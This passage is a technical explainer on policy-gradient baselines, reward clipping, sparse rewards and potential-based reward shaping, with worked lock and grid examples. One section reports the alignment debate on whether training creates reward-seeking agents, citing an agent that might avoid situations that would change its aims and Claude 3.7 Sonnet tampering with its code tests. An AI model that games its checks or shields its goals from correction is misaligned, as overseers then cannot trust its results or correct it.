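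Any fixed baseline between 0 and 1 prevents this lock-in, because both updates then raise θ. In the three-armed bandit, a baseline between 0.7 and 1 works in the same way, and the paper proves that it leads to the best arm with probability 1, even though its variance is higher than the minimum. The minimum-variance baseline starts at about 0.57 when the three arms are equally likely. Because this is below 0.7, choosing the second-best arm reinforces it, and the agent may get stuck there forever. To use this result directly, a programmer would need to know roughly the rewards of the best and second-best arms, which the agent usually has to learn.

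The results from larger tasks are more mixed. In one, an agent crossed a ten-by-ten grid divided into four rooms, with goals worth 0.6 and 0.3 in the rooms next to the starting room and a goal worth 1 in the farthest room. Under the natural gradient, policies trained with low baselines lost their randomness sooner. With a baseline 1 below the minimum-variance one, the agents got stuck on policies that never reached any goal within the time limit. Higher baselines brought larger returns, but the policies did not become fully optimal. Under the ordinary gradient, shifting the baseline up or down made little difference, and when the researchers scaled the shift to the size of the advantages, the higher baseline gave lower returns. The danger of a low baseline is therefore well established for the natural gradient in small tasks, but a high baseline isn't always better.

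### How fast a policy can commit

Chung and colleagues prove that the ordinary gradient converges to the better arm of a two-armed bandit with any bounded baseline, if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. It differs from methods that can lock in permanently on the worse arm in how quickly the policy approaches certainty when it keeps drawing the same action.

Jincheng Mei and several co-authors named this speed the committal rate in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021). Suppose an agent draws the same action at every step, whatever its policy. If the probability of the other actions then falls in proportion to 1/t^κ after t steps, the committal rate for that action is κ. The paper proves that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate on worse actions is small.

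Two examples show why κ = 1 is the dividing line. If the chance of trying something else is 1/2 on the first attempt, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on, the chance of n attempts without an alternative is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × …, which equals 1/(n + 1) and goes to zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the product falls toward 1/2 but never below it, so the agent has an even chance of never trying anything else.

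The ordinary gradient stays within this limit. Its update after action a contains the factor 1 − π(a), so the updates shrink as a becomes more likely, and the probability of the other actions falls no faster than about 1/t. *Small steps no more* (2025), also co-written by Mei, uses this property to prove that the ordinary gradient without a baseline reaches the best action with probability 1 at any constant step size. Earlier proofs required small or shrinking steps.

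The theorem assumes that no two actions have the same mean reward, which excludes a constant reward. The paper leaves open whether this assumption is necessary. But the proof doesn't use it to show that the agent always takes at least two actions infinitely often. So with two actions and a constant reward, the agent never stops trying either one, which agrees with the endless swings described above.

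An outcome that occurs with probability 1 can still take a very long time. Suppose a two-action agent first chooses the worse action, and its return minus the baseline is 1. With a step size of 0.5, the chance that the agent repeats that action for the next 100 attempts is below one in a thousand. Adding 19 to every reward raises the difference between return and baseline to 20, and the first update then raises the probability of the worse action from 50% to 99.3%. The agent now has about a one in three chance of repeating it a million times in a row. Chung and colleagues saw a mild form of this in their bandits, where agents trained with the ordinary gradient and a negative baseline could stay near the wrong policy for a long time.

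Under the natural gradient, an agent with a constant reward can lock in to either action instead of wandering endlessly, because each choice moves θ by at least α towards the chosen action. With a reward of 1, no baseline, a step size of 0.5 and even odds at the start, the agent has a 48% chance of repeating its first action for ever. This does no harm while the rewards are equal, but if the other action later became better, the agent would not find out because it would no longer be trying it.

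*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that subtracting a baseline, the policy's current mean reward, lets an agent trained with the natural gradient converge to the best action with probability 1, with a gap to the optimum that shrinks in proportion to 1/t. With this baseline, the worse arm of a two-armed bandit always has a negative score, so drawing it makes it less likely. When rewards are random, the proof also requires smaller steps for rare actions and for actions whose mean reward is close to the average. The baseline helps by making the updates less aggressive rather than by reducing variance, since the paper shows that the variance of the natural gradient estimate is unbounded with or without it.

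All these guarantees are for policies with a separate parameter for each action, or a single parameter for two actions, and most are for a single state. In a neural network, an update in one state also changes the policy in others, so drift under a constant reward can spread between states.

### A constant reward for every step

A constant drops out only if it adds the same amount to every action's return. A fixed reward at each step doesn't do this when the agent's actions affect how long the episode lasts.

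Suppose an agent in a room can reach a goal in 3 steps, which earns 10 points and ends the episode, or wander until the episode ends after 20 steps. If the agent also earns +1 for every step, wandering has a return of 20 and going to the goal has a return of 3 + 10 = 13. The agent learns to avoid the goal, which is optimal under these rewards.

With a reward of c per step, reaching the goal returns 10 − 17c more than wandering, so the preference reverses when c passes 10/17, or about 0.59. A negative c widens the gap. With −1 per step, the goal returns 7 and wandering returns −20, a gap of 27 instead of 10. This is why programmers often give a small negative reward per step when they want an agent to hurry. But this can also favour quick failure. If the room has a pit that ends the episode in one step with a penalty of 5, falling in returns −6, including the −1 for the step. An agent that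 hasn't yet found the goal will prefer that to wandering for −20.

A baseline doesn't remove this effect, because the +1 per step creates a real difference between the actions. If the agent is equally likely to wander or head for the goal, the value of its position is 16.5, and the advantages are +3.5 for wandering and −3.5 for heading for the goal.

Discounting can change the outcome because it shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, wandering for 20 steps returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …, or about 8.8. Reaching the goal returns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 × 11, or about 10.8, so the agent now prefers the goal. Another remedy, without discounting, is to give the agent all 20 steps' worth of the constant even if it finishes early. Reaching the goal then returns 30 and wandering returns 20, so the gap is 10 again and the constant has no effect.

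An agent can learn from a constant reward when its actions affect how long the episode lasts. In cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, the reward is +1 for every step until the pole falls. Better actions keep the pole up longer and so earn a higher total reward.

### How much a bounded reward can vary

Many rewards have a fixed range, such as 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one. The range and the mean together limit the variance. If a reward R always lies between a and b, neither b − R nor R − a is negative, so

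(b − R)(R − a) ≥ 0

Multiplying this out and taking the average, with μ as the mean of R, gives

E[R²] ≤ (a + b)μ − ab

and since the variance is E[R²] − μ²,

Var(R) ≤ (a + b)μ − ab − μ² = (b − μ)(μ − a)

The variance reaches this limit when the reward takes only the two extreme values. For rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is μ(1 − μ).

| Mean reward | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation |
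|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.218 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.099 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The same limit applies to the variance of the return from a single state if the return stays in that range. Between-action variance is part of that variance, so it can't exceed the limit. Its square root helps set the upper bound on the average update. When the mean return rises from 0.5 to 0.99, the maximum possible value of this square root falls to about a fifth of what it was.

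However, an average over many states can hide useful variation. An agent that always earns 1 in 98 states and earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in two others has an overall mean reward of 0.99. But the variance in those two states is 0.25, and the agent may have a lot to learn there.

The limit on between-action variance is the same at a mean of 0.01 as at 0.99, even though an agent at 0.01 could still gain 0.99 and an agent at 0.99 can gain at most 0.01. Without a baseline, the policy hardly moves when the mean is near 0, because most returns are close to 0, but when the mean is near 1, most returns are close to 1 and the policy drifts almost as if the reward were constant.

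Suppose one action always earns 1.00, another always earns 0.98, and the agent is equally likely to choose either. Without a baseline, the gradient from a single trial is +0.50 or −0.49. Its average is 0.005, and the agent needs about 39,000 trials before that average is two standard errors from zero. With the mean reward of 0.99 as the baseline, both actions give a gradient of exactly 0.005, so every trial's update favors the better action. High rewards are therefore not an obstacle in themselves when each action's reward is constant.

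When outcomes depend partly on luck, a reward ceiling limits both the gap between actions and the variance of their outcomes. If two actions succeed 99% and 97% of the time, it takes about 780 trials for the gap to reach two standard errors. The same gap between 51% and 49% takes about 10,000 trials because the outcomes vary more. But large gaps become rare near the ceiling. Telling 99% from 98% by the same standard takes about 2,400 trials, and almost all the information comes from the roughly 35 that fail.

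### What clipping removes

Programmers can also clip rewards, replacing any reward above a maximum or below a minimum with that limit. Reward clipping is unrelated to the clipping of probability ratios in PPO and GRPO. If rewards are clipped to between −1 and 1, their variance is at most 1 − μ², where μ is their mean, and an occasional huge reward can't badly distort the policy.

The best-known case is DeepMind's early Atari agents (2013 and 2015), which learned to play video games from the screen using a form of Q-learning. Their designers clipped the rewards, turning every positive change in the score into +1 and every negative change into −1. Scores differ greatly from game to game, and clipping made it practical to use the same step size for all of them. The designers acknowledged that the agent could then no longer distinguish a large reward from a small one. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example,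 eating a dot scores 10 points and eating a ghost at least 200, but both are worth 1 after clipping.

Clipping can remove between-action variance. If one action earns 10 and another earns 100, the between-action variance is 45² = 2,025 for an agent that chooses them equally often. After clipping, both earn 1 and the variance is zero. A policy-gradient agent without a baseline would then drift as it does under any constant reward.

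Clipping rewards at 1 can also make an agent prefer the worse action. Suppose one action earns 100 points a tenth of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 10, while another always earns 1. After clipping, the averages are 0.1 and 1, so the agent learns to prefer the second action. Dividing every reward by 100 would keep the range small without changing which action is better, but it would also shrink the gaps between modest rewards.

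### A policy that already earns the maximum

If every action the policy might take earns the maximum reward, the between-action variance and the average update are both zero, regardless of why the policy chooses those actions. This bears on a debate in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their designers intend, about whether training an agent on reward makes it aim to obtain reward.

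In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce a "reward optimizer", which he defines as an agent that earns a lot of reward and would reliably choose getting reward over completing the task if it could have only one. In policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, he says, reward affects a policy only through the updates it produces, and those updates strengthen certain kinds of action in certain kinds of situation. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever led the robot to pick up and bin the rubbish. If the robot has never pressed the button itself, no update has strengthened button-pressing.

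Turner anticipates the objection that if training favours policies that earn high reward, it should favour policies that aim at reward. He answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects. He also points out that the theorems guaranteeing a reward-maximising policy assume much more exploration than a real agent could survive.

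He originally wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, but later corrected this, saying it is not true in general. Baselines are one reason the claim fails. A reward of 1 has no effect on an agent whose baseline is already 1, and it weakens the action that earned it if the baseline is higher.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the main reply in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform one of trying to complete the task, so training should select the first policy over time. He added that limited exploration would plausibly lead an agent to pursue the task instead of the reward only if the two matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition. Steve Byrnes answered that an agent might come to favour the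 task early on, while task and reward still coincided, and then deliberately avoid situations that would change its aims.

Much of this disagreement depends on whether aiming at the reward and aiming at the task earn different rewards, and on how often the agent tries each. Suppose both earn the maximum of 1 in every training situation. Neither has an advantage, so training doesn't consistently push the agent from one to the other. This supports Turner's claim that high reward alone doesn't produce a reward optimizer. But it doesn't show that the agent is aiming at the task, since the same rewards would leave a reward optimizer unchanged.

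Now suppose that aiming at the task earns only 0.98, perhaps because the person with the button sometimes makes mistakes that a reward optimizer could exploit. Because of the 0.02 gap, the average update favours reward-seeking behaviour, as Christiano's argument requires. If the one-parameter policy follows that update with a step size of 0.5, the share of reward-seeking behaviour takes about 1,300 attempts to rise from 10% to 50%. Starting from 0.1%, it takes about 100,000 attempts to reach 50%, and if the agent never behaves that way, the share stays at zero. A neural network might be faster or slower, because what it learns in one situation affects what it does in others.

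Later comments narrowed the dispute but did not settle it. Olli Järviniemi, who had praised the essay in a review, later clarified that reward-seeking behaviour is entirely compatible with its main point. He thought various forms of such behaviour were very likely, and gave the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, tampering with the tests meant to check its code. In his view, the essay refutes the idea that a trained agent must, by definition, aim at reward.

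## Why sparse rewards are hard, and what reward shaping does in theory

When rewards are sparse, an untrained agent may go through a million episodes without ever earning a reward, so all those episodes have the same return.

### A lock with 20 stages

In the earlier example, the agent entered the combination lock's whole code as one action. Suppose instead that the lock has 20 stages, with two buttons at each. The correct button takes the agent to the next stage, while the wrong one takes it to a dead end, where it can only wait until the 20 steps are over. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it presses the correct button at every stage and 0 otherwise.

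An agent that presses buttons at random succeeds on average in one episode out of 2²⁰, or 1,048,576. Until its first success, plain REINFORCE multiplies every gradient by a return of 0, so the policy doesn't change. Subtracting the average return doesn't help, because the average is also 0.

Now suppose someone tells the agent after each press whether it was right. A wrong press still ruins the episode, but the agent then knows which button to press at that stage. It needs at most 20 failed episodes to learn the code, and 10 on average.

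For the agent without this help, the first success takes by far the longest. With one parameter per stage and a step size of 0.5, a single success raises the probability of each correct press from 50% to 56%. That makes the whole code about ten times as likely, so the second success takes about 100,000 further episodes on average, the third about 17,000 and the fourth about 4,100. Credit assignment is easy here because every press in a successful episode was necessary, so almost all the difficulty is in exploration.

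Training usually works on batches of episodes. If each episode succeeds with probability p, the chance that a batch of n episodes contains any success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance of success per attempt | 8 attempts | 64 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 57% | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 47% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 6.2% | 64% |
| 1 in 1,048,576 | 0.0008% | 0.006% | 0.1% |

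An experiment in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the effect on a small scale. A model had to produce a sequence made up of two possible symbols and earned a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. GRPO sampled eight answers to each of 100 prompts per batch. If the model guesses evenly between the symbols, about six of the 100 groups should contain a correct answer at a length of seven, but fewer than one at a length of ten. Over 2,000 training steps, GRPO and PPO made progress on the shorter sequences, but their performance fell steeply as the length rose from seven to ten. GRPO also depended on a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy. Without it, GRPO still got 66.6% of the seven-symbol sequences wrong and learned nothing meaningful beyond eight symbols.

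A common exploration rule, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. In problems with a single choice, it learns only somewhat more slowly than the best methods. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) uses a combination lock to show that over many steps, its learning time can grow exponentially with the length of the episode, because the agent has to guess all the right actions in the same episode.

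The exercise is easier than it looks if the right action is the same at every stage, because a neural network that learns it at one stage is likely to apply it at the others. *The Potential of the Return Distribution for Exploration in RL* (2018) therefore recommends choosing the right action at random for each stage.

### Exact gradients also shrink

Besides the sampling problem, the average update is tiny. At the first stage of the lock, the right button leads to success with probability 2⁻¹⁹ and the wrong one with probability 0, so the between-action variance is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about 10⁻¹². At the last stage, the right button earns one point more than the wrong one, but the agent gets there only once in 524,288 episodes. After accounting for how often the agent reaches each stage, the average gradient is 2⁻²¹, or about 0.0000005, at all 20 stages.

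Even with the exact gradient, an agent using a step size of 0.5 would need nearly half a million updates to reach a 50% success rate. A much larger step size would speed up the start, but it would soon be far too large because the gradient grows almost 40,000-fold as the policy improves.

*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) proves a general result of this kind for a chain of H + 2 states with four actions per state and a reward only at the far end. If the action that leads towards the reward has a probability below 1/4 in every state, the length of the exact gradient is at most (1/3)^(H/4). With H = 600, this bound is below 10⁻⁷¹, although the policy's expected return is at least 75 points below the best possible. Many higher derivatives are just as small, so also using the curvature of the expected return would help little. The theorem's constants are loose, so it covers the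 gradient only when H is above about 560, whereas the lock shows the same decay with 20 stages.

A small gradient can therefore mean either that a policy is nearly optimal or that it rarely reaches the states where its choices matter.

The theorem applies only to methods that follow the policy gradient from a fixed starting state. If some episodes started at the last stage of the chain, the agent would succeed in half of them and learn that stage, and it could then learn the one before it. Algorithms that track which states they have explored can also solve the chain, and the number of episodes they need grows polynomially with its length.

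Researchers have tested such algorithms on harder locks. In *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the longest lock has 100 steps with ten actions at each, so random play would succeed with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. An algorithm designed to seek out new states learned to solve it. *PC-PG* (2020) describes a lock that also gives the agent a small penalty for every correct action and none for entering a dead end. PPO solved the two-step version but failed on longer ones, where the penalties led it into the dead ends. A policy-gradient method with directed exploration succeeded at every length tested.

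### Information sparsity

The lock's code would be just as hard to find without the zero rewards. If the agent gets an extra point at every step, no reward is zero, and each episode returns 20 or 21 instead of 0 or 1.

*An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon, 2021) uses this argument to show that sparsity can't be what makes credit assignment hard. The argument requires every episode to have the same length. If a wrong press ended the episode immediately, the agent would collect more of the extra points the further it got, so its total reward would reflect its progress.

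The authors propose that the real obstacle is a lack of information about the return in the agent's actions. For a given state and action, they compare the distribution of returns after that action with the distribution of returns from the state overall. Their measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Its average over the states and actions that the policy visits is the *mutual information* between action and return, given the state:

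I(action; return | state) = E[ D_KL( p(return | s, a) ‖ p(return | s) ) ]

A task is *ε-information-sparse* if this quantity is at most ε for every policy that the agent might start with.

In the lock, the mutual information for a policy that picks each action with equal probability totals about 0.00002 bits per episode. Specifying the code takes 20 bits, so an agent that learns only from returns needs about a million episodes at that rate. Adding a constant to every return doesn't change these figures.

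Mutual information and between-action variance are both zero when every action leads to the same distribution of returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality implies that the average between-action variance is at most half the mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). An information-sparse task with bounded returns therefore also has small average updates.

An action can carry information about the return even when the average policy gradient update is zero, because mutual information reflects any difference between the actions' return distributions, while the average update depends only on differences in their means. Suppose one action always earns 0.5 and another earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. If the agent chooses them equally often, the action carries one bit of information about the return, but the mean returns are equal, so the between-action variance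 and the average update are both zero.

Multiplying every reward by 10 multiplies the between-action variance by 100 but doesn't change the mutual information. In this respect, mutual information is more like the between-action share of the variance, which also stays the same. In the earlier example with mean rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, the mutual information is about 0.007 bits when the share is 1% and about 0.49 bits when it is 50%.

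However, the measure doesn't separate credit assignment from exploration. If the agent entered the whole code as a single action, credit assignment would be trivial, yet the mutual information would still be about 0.00002 bits. The measure also leaves out what an agent can learn from the states it passes through, which exploration algorithms use to solve the lock.

Arumugam and his co-authors present definitions and proofs but no experiments or learning algorithm. They suggest estimating the quantity by learning the distribution of returns for each state and action. In the lock, learning those distributions would require successes that the agent can't yet find, so the definition helps explain why a task is hard but does little to help solve it.

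### The shaping theorem

Reward shaping adds extra reward for intermediate progress, but the agent may learn to pursue that reward at the expense of the task. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball. It might learn to touch the ball repeatedly instead of trying to win.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this. The programmer assigns every state a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually higher for more promising states. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

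F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem states that a policy is optimal with this bonus exactly when it is optimal without it. The potential can be any function of the state. Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse, that any other bonus may make a worse policy optimal unless the programmer can assume more about the task.

The proof takes only a few lines, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of course slides on the paper, lays out step by step. The best achievable action values satisfy

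Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and both adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + F + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is the same equation for the task with the bonus, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action stays the best. The values under any fixed policy shift in the same way, so nearly optimal policies remain nearly optimal. Without discounting, the potential of the end state has to be zero.

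The minus sign in the bonus keeps the agent from gaining points by moving back and forth. Suppose the agent loses 1 point with each step and the programmer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal. One step forward and one step back then earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = +1, and the agent can repeat this indefinitely. If the bonus is instead a difference in potential, the agent gains 3 points when it steps forward and loses 3 when it steps back, so the loop earns −2, the same as without shaping.

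### What complete returns leave of the bonus

The same cancellation happens over an entire episode. Every potential between the first and the last is added when the agent enters a state and subtracted when it leaves. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total over T steps:

shaped return = original return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential at the end is zero, the shaped return from any state s is the original return minus Φ(s). Because Φ(s) depends only on the state, it acts as a baseline and doesn't change the average REINFORCE update. *Beyond Imitation* (2025), which extracts rewards from example answers, includes a proof for the undiscounted case. The bonus leaves the differences in expected return between actions unchanged, so it can affect only the variance of the updates. If GRPO scores each rollout by its total return, the bonus doesn't affect the variance either, because it shifts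 the total by the same amount for every answer to a prompt, and subtracting the group average removes that shift.

In the lock, let the potential be 1 at every stage the agent can still win from, and 0 in the dead ends and at the end of the episode. With γ = 1, the first wrong press gets a bonus of −1, and every right press before the last gets a bonus of 0. The last right press gets its reward of 1 plus a bonus of −1, for a total of 0. The agent is therefore penalized as soon as it makes a mistake, but whether it can use this penalty depends on how it adds up rewards. In an episode where the first mistake is at the sixth stage, each press receives the following score.

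| Scoring method | Presses 1 to 5 (right) | Press 6 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete return, no bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Complete return with bonus | −1 | −1 |
| Next reward only, no bonus | 0 | 0 |
| Next reward only, with bonus | 0 | −1 |

An agent that uses complete returns assigns equal blame to all six presses. The bonus is a poor baseline early in training because it subtracts 1 from returns that average about 0.000001. Failed episodes, which didn't change the policy without the bonus, now change it at random.

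An agent that counts only the next reward assigns blame only to press 6, the wrong one. An agent that adds up the next three rewards also blames presses 4 and 5. The shorter the horizon, the more precisely this bonus identifies the mistake.

Cutting episodes off early has a similar effect. If each training episode on the lock ends after five presses and nothing beyond them counts, the bonuses add up to Φ(s₅) − Φ(s₀), which is 0 if all five presses were right and −1 if any was wrong. Random play gets five presses right once in 32 episodes, so even an agent that uses complete returns can now learn. But the potential at the cut-off is no longer always zero, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover this case. The potential happens to be accurate here, but a misleading one could make the wrong five presses optimal.

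### One-step learners and their starting values

Q-learning is a one-step method of this kind, because its target is the next reward plus the highest action value in the next state. Suppose all the estimates start at 0 and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target. Without the bonus, the first failed episode changes nothing, because every target is 0. With the bonus, the wrong press at the sixth stage has a target of −1, so its value falls to −0.5. The untried button at that stage still has a value of 0, so an agent that always takes the highest-valued action will press it next time. This agent therefore learns the code after at most 20 failed episodes, just like the agent that someone corrected after every press.

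Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows that adding the potential Φ to an agent's initial Q-values gives the same benefit as the shaping bonus. Suppose one Q-learner starts from estimates Q₀ and receives the bonus, while another starts from Q₀ + Φ and receives only the ordinary reward. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

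The proof is by induction. If the two learners' estimates have changed equally so far, the second learner's value for the next state is higher by Φ(s′) and its current estimate is higher by Φ(s). These differences add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error, which is exactly what the bonus adds to the first learner's error. In the lock, the second learner starts with a value of 1 for both buttons at every stage. A wrong press has a target of 0, so its value falls from 1 to 0.5, the same −0.5 change as before.

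The second learner's estimates are always higher by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Any action-selection rule that depends only on differences between action values, such as ε-greedy or the usual softmax rule, therefore gives both learners the same action probabilities.

Potential-based shaping therefore gives the agent a head start, but can also mislead the agent. Wiewiora warns that an agent may need exponentially many steps to find a goal if its initial value estimates are too low. If they are too high and the environment is deterministic, it needs only polynomially many steps, because it keeps trying actions whose estimates it hasn't yet lowered.

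An agent with high starting values can solve the lock without any knowledge of the code. Suppose every action starts with a value of 1, including waiting in the dead ends, and each waiting step counts as a separate state. The first failure lowers the value of the last waiting step. Later failures lower the values of earlier waiting steps, one at a time, until the reduction reaches the wrong buttons. Each failed episode lowers the value of either one more waiting step, which can happen 19 times, or a wrong button, which needs to happen at most 20 times. So an agent that always takes the action with the highest value fails at most 39 times.

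By Wiewiora's theorem, this is equivalent to starting the Q-values at 0 and subtracting 1 from the reward at the end of every episode. Subtracting this constant helps the Q-learner because it makes every outcome the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, but it does not help a policy-gradient agent that uses complete returns.

Later papers emphasise how much depends on the agent's starting values. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested an ideal potential, the value of each state under the best policy, on a 25-by-25 grid. Even with this potential, whether the agent could easily recognise the best actions depended on its initial estimates. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for Wiewiora's equivalence unrealistically strict, since the two learners must receive the same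 sequence of samples. Wiewiora left open whether shaping has an extra benefit when states are continuous and the agent can't store a separate value for each.

Policy-gradient methods such as PPO also use estimated values, so shaping can help them while those estimates are still wrong. Suppose, though, that the value function has become accurate for the current policy with the bonus included. It then equals V − Φ, and the one-step estimate of the advantage is

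r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ(V(s′) − Φ(s′)) − (V(s) − Φ(s)) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The potential cancels out, so for a beginner at the lock, the advantage at the first stage is again about one in a million. Q-learning avoids this problem because its target assumes the best later choices instead of the beginner's actual ones.

### Bonuses that change returns

An agent that learns from complete returns needs a bonus that doesn't cancel out over the episode. One option is to add the potential itself to the reward at every step, instead of the change in potential. For example, the agent might lose points at each step equal to its distance from the goal. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts these two kinds of bonus for robot control. Arumugam and colleagues use negative distance as an example of a bonus that makes rewards informative as well as frequent. On a large grid, a random agent almost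 never reaches the goal, but nearly every move changes its distance from the goal and therefore its return.

A bonus that changes returns can also change which policy is best. Suppose a wall separates the agent from a goal one square away. The route around the wall takes nine moves, which put the agent at distances of 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and ends the episode, which otherwise lasts 20 steps.

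| | Stay beside the wall | Go round |
|---|---|---|
| Original return | 0 | 1 |
| Return minus the distance at every step | −20 | −23 |
| Return with Φ = −distance, set to 0 at the end | 1 | 2 |

Penalizing distance to the goal at every step makes staying put the better policy. In an open room, this would do no harm, because the shortest path also minimizes the total penalty. If distance is instead used as a potential, going around the wall still scores 1 point more than staying put, as the theorem requires. But the first move away from the wall earns a shaping reward of −1, so a one-step learner initially prefers the wrong action.

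The same trade-off affects language models that act as agents. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training them with reinforcement learning, warns that a model rewarded for individual steps on a web page may keep filling in fields and never submit the form. Rewarding those steps only when the whole task succeeds prevents this, but a model that always fails then gets no reward, so rewards are sparse again.

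*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) derives the bonus from the agent's own attempts. The bonus rewards actions typical of successful attempts and penalises those typical of failures, and the paper proves that the best policy under this reward is also best for the original task. The method learns from examples of success, so it can speed up learning after the first successes but can't help an agent at the lock find its first.

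### When shaping reduces the number of samples

*Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) gives a bound on how much time shaping saves, which none of the results above establishes. The bound applies to UCBVI, an algorithm that explores by optimism. UCBVI adds a bonus to the estimated value of actions it has rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as it tries them more often. Without further information, the size of the bonus depends on H, the number of steps in an episode, because the agent might earn a point at every step.

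Their modified algorithm receives a rough guess Ṽ(s) at the best achievable value of each state, and a factor β such that the true value is never more than βṼ(s). It uses the guess in two ways:

- It scales the exploration bonus by the guess instead of by H, so the agent spends less time testing states that can't be worth much.
- It caps the estimated value of each state at βṼ(s). If an action looks worse than the alternatives even with its next state valued at the cap, the agent soon stops taking it.

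The cap can reduce training the most because once the agent has dropped an action, it no longer visits states that it could reach only through that action. Gupta and colleagues prove a bound on *regret*, the total reward the agent loses by not following the best policy from the start. The bound's leading term grows with the square root of the product of the number of remaining states and the number of episodes. If a good guess lets the agent rule out half the states, it needs about half as many episodes for the same average loss, all else being equal. A good guess also replaces one factor of H in the bound with the largest value of βṼ.

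This use of the guess differs from adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Here the guess affects only where the agent explores, and its influence fades as data accumulates, so the agent still converges to the best policy for the original task. Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use purely potential-based bonuses and mostly design rewards by hand, with some risk of bias. Their theorem doesn't directly cover these hand-designed rewards.

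The experiments tested the algorithm in small simulated mazes where the only reward was 1 at the goal. The guesses were the true optimal values multiplied by random factors within a range set by β. The full method accumulated the least regret in most comparisons, usually followed by the version with only the cap, the version with only scaled bonuses, and the original algorithm, in that order.

The gain from shaping depended heavily on the layout of the maze. In one maze, the agent started in the middle of a long corridor with the goal on the left. The original algorithm explored both directions, while the shaped version largely ignored the right-hand side and learned much faster. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with only one direction to explore, because there was little to rule out.

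Poor guesses slowed learning considerably in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, but did little harm in an open grid unless they were very poor. The algorithm requires β as an input, but a version that estimated β during training performed about as well when the guesses were fairly accurate.

All of these guesses came from the known solution, so the simulations show how much good advice helps but not where a programmer would get it. In the lock, a guess made by multiplying the true values by some factor would give away the code, because every dead end has a true value of 0 and would keep it. In their 1999 tests, Ng and his colleagues used cruder estimates that didn't require a solution. For example, on a grid where four in five moves went as intended, their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. A programmer can write that down for a grid,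 where the distance is visible, but has no comparable estimate for a lock whose code nobody knows.

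## Simulations that separate an agent's skill from luck

Researchers can check whether an agent credits the right actions only if they know which actions those are, so they build small environments where they choose which actions affect the reward and how much luck to add.

### Splitting the return

*Skill or Luck?*, by Pan and Schölkopf, begins with two people who each buy a lottery ticket and pick their favourite numbers. One wins a million dollars. The winner's choice of numbers led to the prize, but in a fair lottery every choice has the same expected prize, so both choices have an advantage of 0 and the difference between the two outcomes is entirely luck.

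To extend this to a series of decisions, Pan and Schölkopf treat the randomness of the environment as a second player, called nature. The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Nature's moves have advantages too: the value of the state it picked minus the average value of the states it might have picked. Without discounting,

return = value of the first state + sum of the agent's advantages + sum of nature's advantages

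This holds exactly for every episode because the values of the intermediate states cancel, as potentials do in reward shaping. At the fork, with even odds and a final coin toss that adds or subtracts 1, the four possible episodes split as follows.

| Episode | Return | Average | Skill | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, coin adds 1 | 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| Up, coin subtracts 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |
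| Down, coin adds 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Down, coin subtracts 1 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |

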